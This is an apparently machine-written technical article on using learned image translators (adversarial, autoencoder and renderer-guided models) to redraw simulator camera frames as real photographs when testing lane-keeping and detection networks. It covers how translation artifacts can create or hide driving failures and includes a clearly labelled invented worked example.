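# Image translation between simulated and real camera domains in failure testing

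## Simulated failures, camera images and the task of a translator

Image translation uses a learned model to redraw a picture from one camera domain in the style of another. In failure testing, the two domains are the virtual camera of a driving simulator and the real camera on a vehicle. Engineers look for failures of driving software in simulators because a crash there harms nobody and they can replay a dangerous moment as often as they like. But the simulator's images are computer graphics, and software that learned to drive from photographs may fail only because the road looks rendered. Such a failure would not happen on a real road. To check for this, testers redraw the simulator's frames to look like photographs, run the same test again and see whether the failure is still there.

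A translator is the learned model that redraws the image. Sim-to-real translation makes a simulator frame look as if a real camera took it, and real-to-sim translation makes a real frame look as if the simulator rendered it.

### A network that steers from one picture

The usual example of a camera-based controller is DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA that Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. The network takes one frame from a front camera and outputs $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. Negative values steer left, positive values steer right, and zero means straight ahead. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights. One layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract visual features, and three fully connected layers turn those features into a steering command. The team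 collected about 72 hours of human driving and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's command and the driver's.

The network steers by whatever image features correlated with the driver's steering in the training data, with no explicit definition of a lane marking. A change in texture or light that a person would ignore can therefore alter its steering command. Testers keep the network's weights fixed and treat it as the system under test, meaning the system whose failures they are trying to find.

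### Simulated counterexamples

A failure needs a requirement to break. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the usual scheme. A test case fixes the parameters of a situation, such as how long a pedestrian hesitates in the road. The simulator runs it and produces a trace, the record of what happened over time, and a monitor checks the trace against a safety property. Searching for test cases that violate the property is known as falsification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the same definition with a score $\rho$ that falls below zero when a run violates its specification. For lane keeping a suitable score is

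$$\rho = \min_t \,(d_{\max} - |d_t|),$$

where $d_t$ is the car's distance from the lane centre at time $t$ and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance allowed. With a limit of 1 metre, a car that strays 1.3 metres scores −0.3, and the run is a simulated counterexample.

Lane-keeping studies usually count out-of-bounds events, in which the vehicle leaves its lane by more than a set threshold, but the threshold varies between studies. Bojarski and colleagues reset the car once it was a metre off centre. Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, counted an event when at least half of the car was outside the lane. Raw failure counts from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

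### Why rendered pictures cast doubt on a failure

Amini and Nejati found that four lane-keeping networks had a steering error of 0.245 on images like those they were trained on and 0.522 on images from a different simulator. Part of that increase may come from how the correct angles were obtained, since a human driver supplied them for one set and an automatic controller for the other. Still, a network whose error doubles when the image source changes will leave the lane in places where it would otherwise have stayed in it.

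Better graphics do not remove the doubt about simulated failures. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) states formally that a synthetic image can be close to the real one, pixel for pixel, and still lead the network to a different output. The two images need to be close as the network processes them, which people cannot judge well by eye.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, calls the two resulting types of error false alarms and false confidence. A false alarm is a failure in the test that does not occur in reality, so engineers look for a defect that the vehicle does not have. False confidence is a pass in the test where the real system would fail. It is the more dangerous error because nothing prompts anyone to look further.

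*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes an alternative to image translation for filtering out false alarms. The method runs each failing scenario in three simulators and treats a failure as valid only if it recurs in all of them. This filters out failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator, but not those caused by something all three share, such as the use of rendered images instead of camera images.

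### The loop, and the two places for a translator

A driving test is a loop because each steering command changes what the camera records next. With a translator, the loop runs as follows.

1. At time $t$ the simulator holds a state $s_t$: the car's position, heading and speed, together with the road and everything on it.
2. The renderer draws what a camera on the car would record, $y_t = R(s_t)$.
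3. The translator redraws that frame in the style of a real camera, $x_t = T(y_t)$.
4. The network turns the redrawn frame into a command, $u_t = f(x_t)$.
5. The vehicle model moves the car, $s_{t+1} = P(s_t, u_t)$, and the loop returns to step 2.

An ordinary simulator test is the same loop without step 3. The translator changes only the picture, while the simulator's road, tyres, brakes and rule for deciding whether the car is out of bounds stay the same. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built such a loop in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, with a translator that learned from diffusion models (image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step). They point out that friction and traction do not change with the weather in the picture, so a road redrawn under snow grips like a dry one.

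The network steers by $x_t$, while the simulator evaluates the run by $s_t$. Baresi and colleagues warn that a generator can widen a road or add an intersection that the scene does not contain. If the translated image shows a left bend where the simulated road is straight, a network that follows the image perfectly will leave the road, and the test will record a failure. Content or texture that the translator introduces is called a translation artifact. A semantic check guards against the worst artifacts by automatically testing whether task-relevant content, usually the road, has the same shape before and after translation.

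A translator also cannot repair errors in step 5. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) divides the mismatch between simulation and reality into a perception gap (what the sensors deliver) and an actuation gap (how the vehicle responds to commands), which together produce a gap in behaviour. In its experiments on a small indoor vehicle, perception contributed more to the difference in behaviour than actuation did. This is encouraging for translation, although one would expect vehicle dynamics to matter least for a light car at low speed in a laboratory.

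The other place for a translator is behind a real camera on a physical vehicle. The translator redraws each camera frame in the simulator's style, and a network trained in simulation uses the result to steer. *VR-Goggles for Robots* (2018) presents this arrangement. Because the vehicle moves in the real world, artifacts in the translated images could cause a collision.

### Stored frames, moving vehicles and matched pictures

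In a single-image test, also called offline or model-level testing, testers feed stored frames to the network and score each output against a correct answer. In a closed-loop test, also called online or system-level testing, the controller's outputs move the vehicle and so determine the next frame. Single-image tests take few resources to run, but they miss how errors build up. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with its heading one degree off drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second. If nothing corrects it, it is a metre off centre in under six seconds, even though no single frame need show a large mistake.

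*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared single-image and closed-loop tests of steering networks. Large errors in the single-image test always led to severe safety violations in the closed loop, but many closed-loop violations did not show up in the single-image test. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a simulator with a small physical car. The steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but the cars drove different paths. Agreement on individual frames is therefore weak evidence that a failure will still occur when the car is driving.

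Single-image tests allow a direct comparison with reality if the simulated and real images are paired, meaning that they show the same scene from the same viewpoint. Testers can then compare the network's output on the rendered frame, the translated frame and the photograph. Such pairs are scarce. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) took 1,064 pairs of street scenes from an existing dataset, but for lane keeping they aligned frames by hand and obtained 197. Unpaired images are two collections that show the same sort of scene but don't match frame by frame. They are enough to train some translators, such as CycleGAN, but not to check the output for one frame against its real counterpart.

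The same few materials recur throughout this research:

- KITTI is a dataset of six hours of real traffic, which Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, recorded from a Volkswagen station wagon with cameras, a laser scanner and satellite positioning.
- Virtual KITTI is a computer-generated copy of some KITTI videos, introduced by Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*; *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) renders the same five sequences with newer graphics.
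- DAVE-2 names a design more than a fixed network. Stocco and colleagues describe theirs as three convolutional and five fully connected layers, where NVIDIA's original has five and three.
- DonkeyCar is an open-source platform for self-driving remote-control cars that, as Donkeycar's *About Donkey* explains, includes a simulator. Researchers use it at 1:16 scale as a cheap physical check.
- The Udacity simulator began as a teaching tool for students who train networks to copy human driving, according to Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017).
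- BeamNG is the simulator in which Amini and Nejati ran their closed-loop tests. Their "real" lane-keeping images came from Udacity's simulator, so for that task both of their domains are rendered.
- CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving by Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017).

### Failure preservation

If a scenario fails in the plain simulator and fails again when testers rerun it with a translator in the loop, the second failure can match the first at three increasingly strict grades. The same-outcome grade requires only that the run break its requirement again, in any way. The same-manner grade requires it to fail in the same way, for example with the car leaving the lane on the same side of the same bend at about the same moment. The same-cause grade also requires the same image content to drive the error, such as a shadow across the lane edge. Full failure preservation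 means the same-cause grade, but most published counts establish only the same outcome.

A network can produce the same output for a real and a synthetic image while relying on different evidence in each. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) give the example of a steering network that chooses the same angle in both scenes but relies on lane boundaries in the real one and on artifacts in the sky in the synthetic one. An engineer who responded to such a test by repairing how the network handles lane edges would be fixing the wrong problem, because the output in the synthetic scene depended on the sky artifacts.

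Comparing outcomes before and after translation across a set of scenarios sorts the failures into three groups. A kept failure occurs both times, a lost failure only before translation, and a new failure only after it. Lost failures are ambiguous because the rendered look may have caused the failure, in which case translation has removed a false alarm, or the translator may have smoothed away what made the scene hard. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) describes an example of such smoothing. When the simulated car was almost off the road, a view far from anything in the real training images, the translator produced a picture closer to ordinary driving. This helped in training, where the strong corrective steering label stayed attached to the milder picture. In a failure test, the same change would make the most dangerous scenes look safer.

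New failures are ambiguous too, since each may be a real weakness that the plain graphics concealed or may be caused by an artifact. Chance adds to both groups. Fremont and colleagues saw repeated simulations of one test case differ because the driving software was not deterministic, so a careful tester also repeats the untranslated runs to learn how many failures appear or disappear by chance.

### A worked example with invented numbers

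All figures in this example are invented. A team runs 1,000 scenarios in a simulator, and 200 fail. It then runs the scenarios through translator A and, separately, through translator B, and 130 fail each time. Finally, it drives all 1,000 on a real road, which would be too expensive in practice, and 150 fail.

| Invented data | A: fails on road | A: safe on road | B: fails on road | B: safe on road |
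|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept failures | 90 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Lost failures | 30 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| New failures | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Passes both times | 22 | 758 | 22 | 758 |

Before translation, 120 of the 200 failures were true and 80 were false alarms. Translator A removed 60 of the false alarms and hid 30 true failures, while translator B removed 15 and hid 75. After translation, 98 of the 130 failures were true with A (75%), compared with 53 of 130 with B (41%). Both translators reduced the total from 200 to 130, with 110 failures kept, 90 lost and 20 new, so only the road results distinguish them.

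The better translator, A, reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more road failures. The plain simulator missed 30 of the 150 failures. With A, the test misses 52. The plain simulator had caught 30 of these and missed the other 22.

Two studies compared simulated outcomes with physical ones, though neither used a translator. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) placed patches of noise on the camera images of a small rover. In 58 comparisons both the simulated and physical rovers failed, in 3 only the simulated one did, in 28 only the physical one did, and in 31 neither did. So 95% of the simulated failures also occurred physically, but only 67% of the physical failures occurred in simulation. These percentages are less certain than they would be with 120 independent comparisons, because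 the study used 60 noise patterns and simulated each twice. In contrast, Fremont and colleagues, testing a full-size car that turned towards a pedestrian dummy, found that safe simulated results were more reliable than unsafe ones. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the safe ones were safe.

A simulator can therefore err mainly by reporting false failures or mainly by missing real ones, and the value of a translator that lowers the failure count depends on which error is more common. In the rover's case, such a translator could have removed up to 3 false alarms but hidden up to 58 true failures.

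## Translators trained as adversarial networks

Whether a translator removes false alarms or hides true failures depends on what its training rewarded. Lambertenghi and Stocco, writing in 2024, called generative adversarial networks the most popular kind of image generator. Such a network is really two networks with opposed goals. The generator $G$ redraws a simulator frame $y$ as a new picture $G(y)$. The discriminator $D$ receives a picture and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Training alternates between them: one step adjusts $D$ to separate photographs from redrawn frames more sharply, and the next adjusts $G$ to make that separation harder. Both steps act on the same quantity,

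$$\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_y[\log(1 - D(G(y)))],$$

where $x$ is a real photograph and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training images. $D$ maximises it and $G$ minimises it. If $D$ gives a photograph 0.9 and a redrawn frame 0.2, the sum is about −0.33. If $D$ can do no better than 0.5 for every picture, the sum is about −1.39.

The discriminator learns whatever separates the two collections, such as colour, sensor noise or the grain of asphalt, so nobody has to define what makes a picture look real. But the formula doesn't require $G(y)$ to correspond to $y$. A generator that ignored its input and produced a convincing photograph of some other road would score just as well. The designs below differ mainly in how they add this requirement.

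### pix2pix, which learns from pairs

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, introduced pix2pix, a translator that needs paired images. Its loss is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y,x}[\log D(y,x)] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log(1 - D(y,G(y)))] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y,x}\big[\lVert x - G(y)\rVert_1\big].$$

The discriminator now receives the input along with the output, so it can penalise a realistic picture of the wrong scene. The last term, the L1 loss, sums the absolute pixel differences between the output and the actual photograph. The team set its weight $\lambda$ to 100.

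The L1 loss alone gives blurry pictures, while the adversarial terms alone give sharp pictures with artifacts. The blur arises because the output with the smallest expected error is a compromise between all the plausible ones. Isola and colleagues measured the effect on German street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where the generator produced a photograph from a map of labelled regions. They then ran the generated photographs through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel a class such as road or car. The network labelled 42% of pixels correctly when the generator was trained with L1 alone, 57% with the adversarial terms alone, and 66% with both, compared with 80% on real photographs. When the discriminator did not receive the input and there was no L1 loss, the figure was 22%, and the generator produced nearly the same picture every time.

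The architecture, along with the loss, helps keep the scene in place. The generator has skip connections, which carry fine detail such as the position of edges directly from its early layers to its late ones. The discriminator scores small patches, 70 by 70 pixels in the standard version, and averages the scores. It therefore evaluates local texture, while the L1 loss constrains the broad layout. The method can work with few images (400 were enough for building facades), which matters for lane keeping because paired images are scarce.

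### CycleGAN, which learns from two unmatched collections

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, removed the need for pairs. CycleGAN trains two generators at once: $G_R$ turns simulator frames into real-looking ones, and $G_S$ turns real frames into simulator-looking ones. Each has its own discriminator, $D_R$ for real photographs and $D_S$ for simulator frames. The full objective is

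$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathbb{E}_x[\log D_R(x)] + \mathbb{E}_y[\log(1 - D_R(G_R(y)))] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}_y[\log D_S(y)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D_S(G_S(x)))] \\
&+ \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_y\lVert G_S(G_R(y)) - y\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_x\lVert G_R(G_S(x)) - x\rVert_1\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The generators minimise it and the discriminators maximise it. The first line rewards $G_R$ for output that resembles the real collection, and the second rewards $G_S$ for output that resembles the simulator's. The third line, the cycle-consistency loss, penalises any change in a simulator frame that goes through $G_R$ and back through $G_S$, or in a real frame that goes the other way. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 and replaced the logarithms with squared errors to stabilise training.

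For some tasks, *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* adds an identity loss, $\mathbb{E}_x\lVert G_R(x) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\lVert G_S(y) - y\rVert_1$, which penalizes a generator for changing an image that already belongs to its target domain. Without this loss, the translator often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, because the other loss terms did not penalize a change of tint.

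On the same street-scene task, pix2pix reached 71% pixel accuracy in this team's comparison and CycleGAN reached 52%. Removing the cycle loss lowered CycleGAN's pixel accuracy only to 51%, but its accuracy averaged over classes, which counts small objects as much as roads, fell from 17% to 11%. When translating photographs to label maps, training without the cycle loss collapsed and produced identical maps for different photographs. The cycle loss therefore keeps the output dependent on the input, but much of the content can still be wrong.

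Zhu and colleagues report that their horse-to-zebra translator failed on a picture of a person riding a horse because its training images contained no riders. This matters for testing because a search for driving failures targets unusual scenes, which are the ones least represented in a translator's training images.

### UNIT and the first weather tests

*Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (2017) describes UNIT, another early design, which assumes that two pictures of one scene in different styles have the same latent code, a compact list of numbers standing for something like "car in front, trees in back". Each domain has an encoder that turns images into codes and a generator that turns codes back into images. To translate an image, UNIT encodes it with the first domain's encoder and decodes the result with the second's generator. According to *GANtruth* (2018), the two domains'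 networks share the weights of the layers closest to the code, which helps the code keep the same meaning in both. The loss is the sum of a reconstruction loss within each domain, the adversarial terms, and a cycle loss. Cycle consistency follows from a shared code but does not guarantee one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, used UNIT to redraw sunny highway frames as snow or heavy rain. They took images of bad weather from online videos and manually removed frames showing windscreen wipers. They fed each original and its redrawn copy to three public steering networks and counted the pairs whose steering angles differed by more than a set tolerance. In rain, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the three networks produced 5,279, 710 and 656 such pairs.

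A network called Autumn had the largest count, which stayed at exactly 5,279 when the tolerance rose to 40 degrees. That looks more like a complete breakdown than a weakness in wet weather. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. But it also steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and a translator that redraws each frame separately could corrupt that motion. Nobody can tell which explanation is right from the counts alone, because they come from stored frames and there was no real drive in the rain along the same road to compare them with.

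### Cheaper translators

CycleGAN is hard to train because four networks have to improve together. Neural style transfer avoids training a translator at all. It needs one content image $c$, such as a simulator frame, and one style image $s$, such as a photograph. Starting from the content image, it adjusts the pixels of the output $z$ step by step to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \sum_{l \in \text{deep}} \lVert \phi_l(z) - \phi_l(c)\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{l \in \text{early}} \lVert \Gamma_l(z) - \Gamma_l(s)\rVert^2.$$

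Here $\phi_l$ is the response of layer $l$ in a pretrained image-recognition network, $\beta$ sets the weight of style relative to content, and $\Gamma_l$ is the Gram matrix of that layer. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together across the whole image, but not where they occur. This describes texture fairly well, but the style term does not depend on whether the photograph's grey grain lands on the road or on the sky, so only the content term preserves the layout of the scene.

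The result depends heavily on the chosen photograph. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021) note in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* that related photographic style-transfer methods can shift colours unrealistically or flicker as the view changes, and the view changes constantly in a closed-loop test.

Amini and Nejati proposed a translator called SAEVAE to avoid both CycleGAN's training cost and style transfer's slowness. It consists of two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. They first train a variational autoencoder $V$, which compresses each image to a range of likely codes instead of a single one, on real images only. As a result it rebuilds real images well and other images badly. They then freeze its weights and train a sparse autoencoder $A$, which describes each image with few active features, on simulator frames with the loss

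$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert A(y) - y\rVert_1 + \alpha\, \lVert V^*(A(y)) - A(y)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term keeps the output close to the simulator frame. The second term is large when the frozen network $V^*$ cannot rebuild the output, which suggests that the output does not look like the real images. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The training is not adversarial, since only $A$ changes. Only $A$ runs during a test.

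Amini and Nejati measured translation times of 0.05 seconds per frame for SAEVAE, 0.30 for CycleGAN and 4.69 for neural style transfer, and found SAEVAE the most helpful of the three in their tests. At those speeds, translating a one-minute drive at 20 frames per second takes one minute, six minutes and about an hour and a half, respectively.

SAEVAE's second term has a drawback for failure testing. $V^*$ reconstructs familiar content best, so if a simulated road contains an object that is absent from the real training images, the translator can lower the loss by fading it out. Raising $\alpha$ strengthens this effect.

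### A mirrored road that costs nothing

The cycle loss seems to guarantee that a translated frame still shows the same scene, but it guarantees only that the other generator can undo the change. Take a plain track with no signs or traffic, on which left and right bends are equally common in both image collections. Let $g$ and $h$ be a faultless pair of translators, so that $h(g(y)) = y$ and $g(h(x)) = x$, and let $M$ flip an image left to right. Now build a worse pair that also mirrors every picture:

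$$G_R(y) = M(g(y)), \qquad G_S(x) = h(M(x)).$$

Flipping twice restores the image, so $G_S(G_R(y)) = h(M(M(g(y)))) = y$, and the same holds in the other direction, which makes the cycle loss zero. Mirroring does not change the adversarial losses either, because a mirrored picture of this track is as realistic as the original. CycleGAN's objective therefore has exactly the same value for the mirroring pair as for the faultless one. But the mirroring pair makes a right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres, for which the correct command is $1/r = +0.02$, look like a left-hand bend, for which it is $-0.02$, so the car leaves the simulated road at every bend.

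A real CycleGAN is unlikely to mirror the road, although its main losses do not prevent it. Lettering and the side on which traffic drives in the training images would expose the flip, and the optional identity loss would penalise it. The generator also builds each output pixel mostly from nearby input pixels, so it has trouble moving content across the picture. Zhu and colleagues had little success with tasks that required a change of shape.

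Swaps that preserve the layout of the image are easier for the network, and they do occur. Zhu and colleagues saw the labels for trees and buildings swap. In *CyCADA*, Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017) turned photographs of house numbers into handwritten digits and found cases in which one digit became a convincing picture of another, then turned back into the original on the return trip. These cases satisfied both the adversarial and the cycle terms even though the intermediate digit was wrong.

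The L1 terms in pix2pix and SAEVAE rule out mirroring because they compare pixels at fixed positions, but they only weakly protect small details such as a distant car or a worn lane marking. A car of 16 by 12 pixels covers 0.3% of a 256 by 256 image. If erasing it changes those pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error rises by less than 0.001. Making the whole image 1% too bright raises the error more than ten times as much.

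### When the real images contain more cars

Adversarial training matches one collection of images to another, and collections differ in content as well as appearance. Suppose that cars appear in 10% of the simulator frames and 30% of the real ones. To match the real collection exactly, a translator has to show cars in 30% of its output frames. If it keeps the existing cars, it must add cars to another 20% of all frames, which is about 22% ($20/90$) of the frames that had none. If the two shares were swapped, it would have to remove the cars from two thirds of the frames that had them.

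The same arithmetic applies to the shape of the road. Testers looking for failures tend to generate sharp bends, while real recordings consist largely of gentle driving. If sharp bends make up 40% of the simulated frames and 10% of the real ones, the translator must flatten three quarters of them to match the real distribution perfectly. Adversarial training pushes it in that direction, but the cycle loss and the generator's difficulty with changing shapes both counteract this, so three quarters is an upper limit.

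Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed the effect in an early experiment on synthetic brain scans. They translated one type of scain into another and set the share of target images with tumours at eleven levels from 0% to 100%. At each level they trained a CycleGAN, a paired adversarial translator and a translator with only an L1 loss, for a total of 33 models. They then translated 300 held-out scans and used a separate classifier to detect tumours in the results.

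The more tumours there were among CycleGAN's target images, the more patients appeared to have one in its output. At the extremes, it removed tumours from sick patients and added them to healthy ones. Diagnoses based on the paired model's output varied less, although its pixel errors still changed with the share of tumours in the training images. The L1 model was the most consistent and failed mainly when its training images contained no tumours. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The comparison also favoured the paired models, because their source and target images always had the same share of tumours, whereas CycleGAN had a balanced source and a skewed target.

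Richter and colleagues found the equivalent problem in street scenes. Frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V usually have sky at the top, where Cityscapes photographs often have trees. Many Cityscapes photographs also show a star on the bonnet of the recording car. A discriminator can therefore identify a real photograph by leaves at the top or a star at the bottom, and training against it pushes the generator to add these features. Several adversarial translators added trees to the sky and stars along the lower edge. Matching the number of trees in the two collections is therefore not enough if the trees are in different places.

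### Source detail hidden in the output

The terms of CycleGAN's objective can conflict. If the adversarial terms lead one generator to add a car to an empty frame, the cycle loss still requires the return generator to reproduce the empty frame. To do this, the return generator must somehow distinguish the added car from cars that were in the original frames.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that a trained CycleGAN can hide the details it needs to reconstruct an image in its translation of that image. They trained one to turn aerial photographts into street maps and back. A white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, but the dots reappeared in exactly the right places when the network turned the map back into a photograph. The map contained them as a faint, fine-grained signal that people could not see. Noise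 with an amplitude of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression.

A low cycle loss is therefore poor evidence that the visible content survived. The hidden signal may also affect the system under test. Chu and colleagues compare it to an adversarial attack, a change too small for people to notice that sharply alters a network's output. They examined its effect only on CycleGAN's own return generator, but a steering network receives the same pixels and might react to the signal too. A quick test is to compress the translated frames slightly and run them again. If the steering changes much more than it does for similarly compressed real frames, the original result depended on detail that people can't see.

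Chu and colleagues proposed giving the translator an extra image channel to store the surplus information openly. Later work for driving scenes has focused on checking the content itself.

### Losses that check the content

CyCADA, the method of Hoffman and colleagues, adds a semantic-consistency loss to CycleGAN. They first train a recognition network $C$ on labelled source images, here the simulator's, and fix its weights. Translation should then leave its answer unchanged:

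$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(C(G_R(y)),\, \hat{c}(y)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(C(G_S(x)),\, \hat{c}(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\hat{c}(y)$ is the class that $C$ considers most likely for the untranslated image, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving that class a low probability. The added loss resolved the swapped digits.

The protection the semantic loss gives is limited by the accuracy of $C$. When Hoffman and colleagues removed the cycle loss and relied on the semantic loss, some digits still changed because the classifier was weak. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Mobile Semantic Segmentation* (2020) warns that putting too much weight on an imperfect segmentation network can cause artifacts. The choice of classes also matters. The 19 street-scene classes that Hoffman and colleagues used for Cityscapes include road and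 pavement but not lane markings. A network with those classes would label the whole road surface as road even if the centre line had been erased, so the loss would be zero for the error that matters most in lane keeping.

Using the steering network itself as $C$ would defeat the purpose of translation. Training would reward the translator for preserving the network's output on the rendered frame, so every false alarm would remain after translation.

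Hoffman and colleagues left the semantic loss out of CyCADA for road scenes because the networks did not all fit in memory together. Their translator smoothed away most of the game's rough road texture and tended to add a bonnet ornament at the bottom of the picture. Richter and colleagues later saw the same ornaments in images that Hoffman's team supplied, and suggested that a segmentation network trained only on game images had guided the translation badly. They also suggested training on large pieces of each image as a cause. If the images came from the 2017 experiments, the segmentation network played no part in the translation, and the second cause is the better explanation.

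*AWADA* (Menke, Wenzel and Schwung, 2022) adapted the idea to vehicle detection. It kept a semantic loss, but used a detector's proposals to mark the regions that might hold an object and set the adversarial loss to zero elsewhere. The generator therefore gets no adversarial reward for adding trees to the sky. On street scenes with artificial fog, a detector trained on the resulting images reached an average precision of 44.8, compared with 38.7 without the weighting. This result shows that the images are useful for training, but good training images can contain errors that would spoil a test. The method as it stands would also suit lane keeping poorly, since the empty road falls mostly outside the marked regions and would get little translation.

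### Guidance from the renderer

A simulator has data about its scene that a translator would otherwise have to infer from the image. Richter and colleagues gave their translator the renderer's G-buffers, which record the distance, surface direction, material and lighting at each pixel. The generator uses them to adjust its features at every scale. An extra loss uses a separate image-recognition network to measure structural differences between input and output, and penalises large ones.

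Richter and colleagues also dealt directly with the mismatch between the rendered and real collections. Earlier methods had shown the discriminator pieces that covered 30–50% of an image. Richter and colleagues cut this to about 7% and matched each rendered piece with real pieces of similar content, so that the discriminator compared sky with sky. Larger pieces and random matching brought back the false trees and stars, which is good evidence that differences in layout had caused them. Without the G-buffers, the pictures scored as less realistic, but that experiment did not measure how much content changed.

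*GeRM* (2026), a more recent renderer-guided model, fills part of that gap. In its comparison, only the version with G-buffers kept objects aligned with the input over repeated steps. Users can also choose how strictly the output follows the buffers. Looser settings produce richer textures but also add new objects, so the strict setting is safer for failure testing, even if the images look less convincing.

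Pasios and Nikolaidis (2024), in *CARLA2Real*, built the method of Richter and colleagues into the CARLA simulator. With the published settings it took 1.35 seconds per frame on their computer. A smaller generator and optimised software raised the speed to 13 frames per second, fast enough for closed-loop tests. Some artifacts remained:

- Training beyond roughly 360,000 to 400,000 steps introduced errors, most visibly in trees.
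- When the simulator ran without waiting for the translator, the label map could lag one frame behind, and ghost outlines appeared around objects against the sky during fast turns.
- The translator changed the shape of vegetation, giving crude triangular trees a full head of leaves.

They also report an outside comparison in which the original method removed palm trees and put unnatural light on cars.

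G-buffers protect lane markings, which matter to a steering network, less than one might expect. Paint is flat, so it leaves no trace in the buffers for distance and surface direction. It shows up only in those that record colour or material, and Pasios and Nikolaidis found some of CARLA's material buffers nearly empty, especially in its older towns. Renderer guidance also works only when translating from simulated to real images, because a real camera produces no G-buffers.

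### Artifacts and the failures they could create or hide

Lambertenghi and Stocco list faults that other researchers have found in such images, including omission, hallucination (invention), colour bleeding (an object's colour spreads over its boundary), feature blending (two objects merge) and wrong texture. The consequences in the table below are deductions from how each task uses the picture, not measurements.

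| Artifact | Lane keeping: could create | Lane keeping: could hide | Vehicle detection: could create | Vehicle detection: could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Car drifts out because a lane line is gone | Confusion by a shadow or tar seam that has vanished | A "missed" car that is no longer in the picture | A miss caused by a pole or branch in front of the car |
| Invention | Car follows a false line or junction | Failure on worn paint, now redrawn as a clear line | A "false" detection of a car that the translator painted | A miss of a faint, distant car, now drawn in full |
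| Colour bleeding | Car steers off-centre because the verge colour covers the road edge | Reaction to a hard shadow edge, now softened | Miss of a car tinted like the road | Miss of a grey car on grey asphalt, now tinted |
| Feature blending | Car follows a kerb that has merged with the lane line | Failure at a broken line whose dashes have joined up | Two neighbouring cars counted as one | Miss of a half-hidden car whose parts have merged into a whole |
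| Wrong texture | Network no longer treats the surface as road | Failure on cracked or patched asphalt, now smooth | Miss of a car with foliage on its bodywork | Miss of an unusual vehicle, now drawn like a common one |

Hoffman and colleagues observed the smoothed asphalt listed in the last row in their output. Omission and invention are the easiest faults to catch automatically, since a segmentation network can count the cars before and after translation, but the same check may miss a road edge that has moved by a few pixels.

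How much an artifact matters also depends on how long it lasts. In a closed loop at 10 metres per second and 20 frames per second, the car travels only half a metre after a single bad frame before the next one allows a correction. Artifacts are dangerous when they recur in every frame of one kind of scene, such as a lane line that fades on sharp bends, because they push the car the same way until it leaves the lane.

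When an artifact hides a failure, there is no crash to investigate. Testers can still find some of these artifacts by opening the translated frames of failures that disappeared and checking whether the feature that caused the original error is still visible. Image-quality scores cannot replace this check, because Lambertenghi and Stocco found that existing scores do not consistently match the behaviour of the driving network.

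## Translators built on diffusion and video models

An adversarial translator learns one change, from the simulator images in its training set to the real ones. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images of every kind, usually with captions, so a tester can take a pretrained one and request fog, dusk or wet asphalt in a text prompt without first collecting photographs. Because the model can draw almost any street, it can also replace the simulator's street with a different one, and much of the work is in limiting what it changes.

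### How denoising produces a picture

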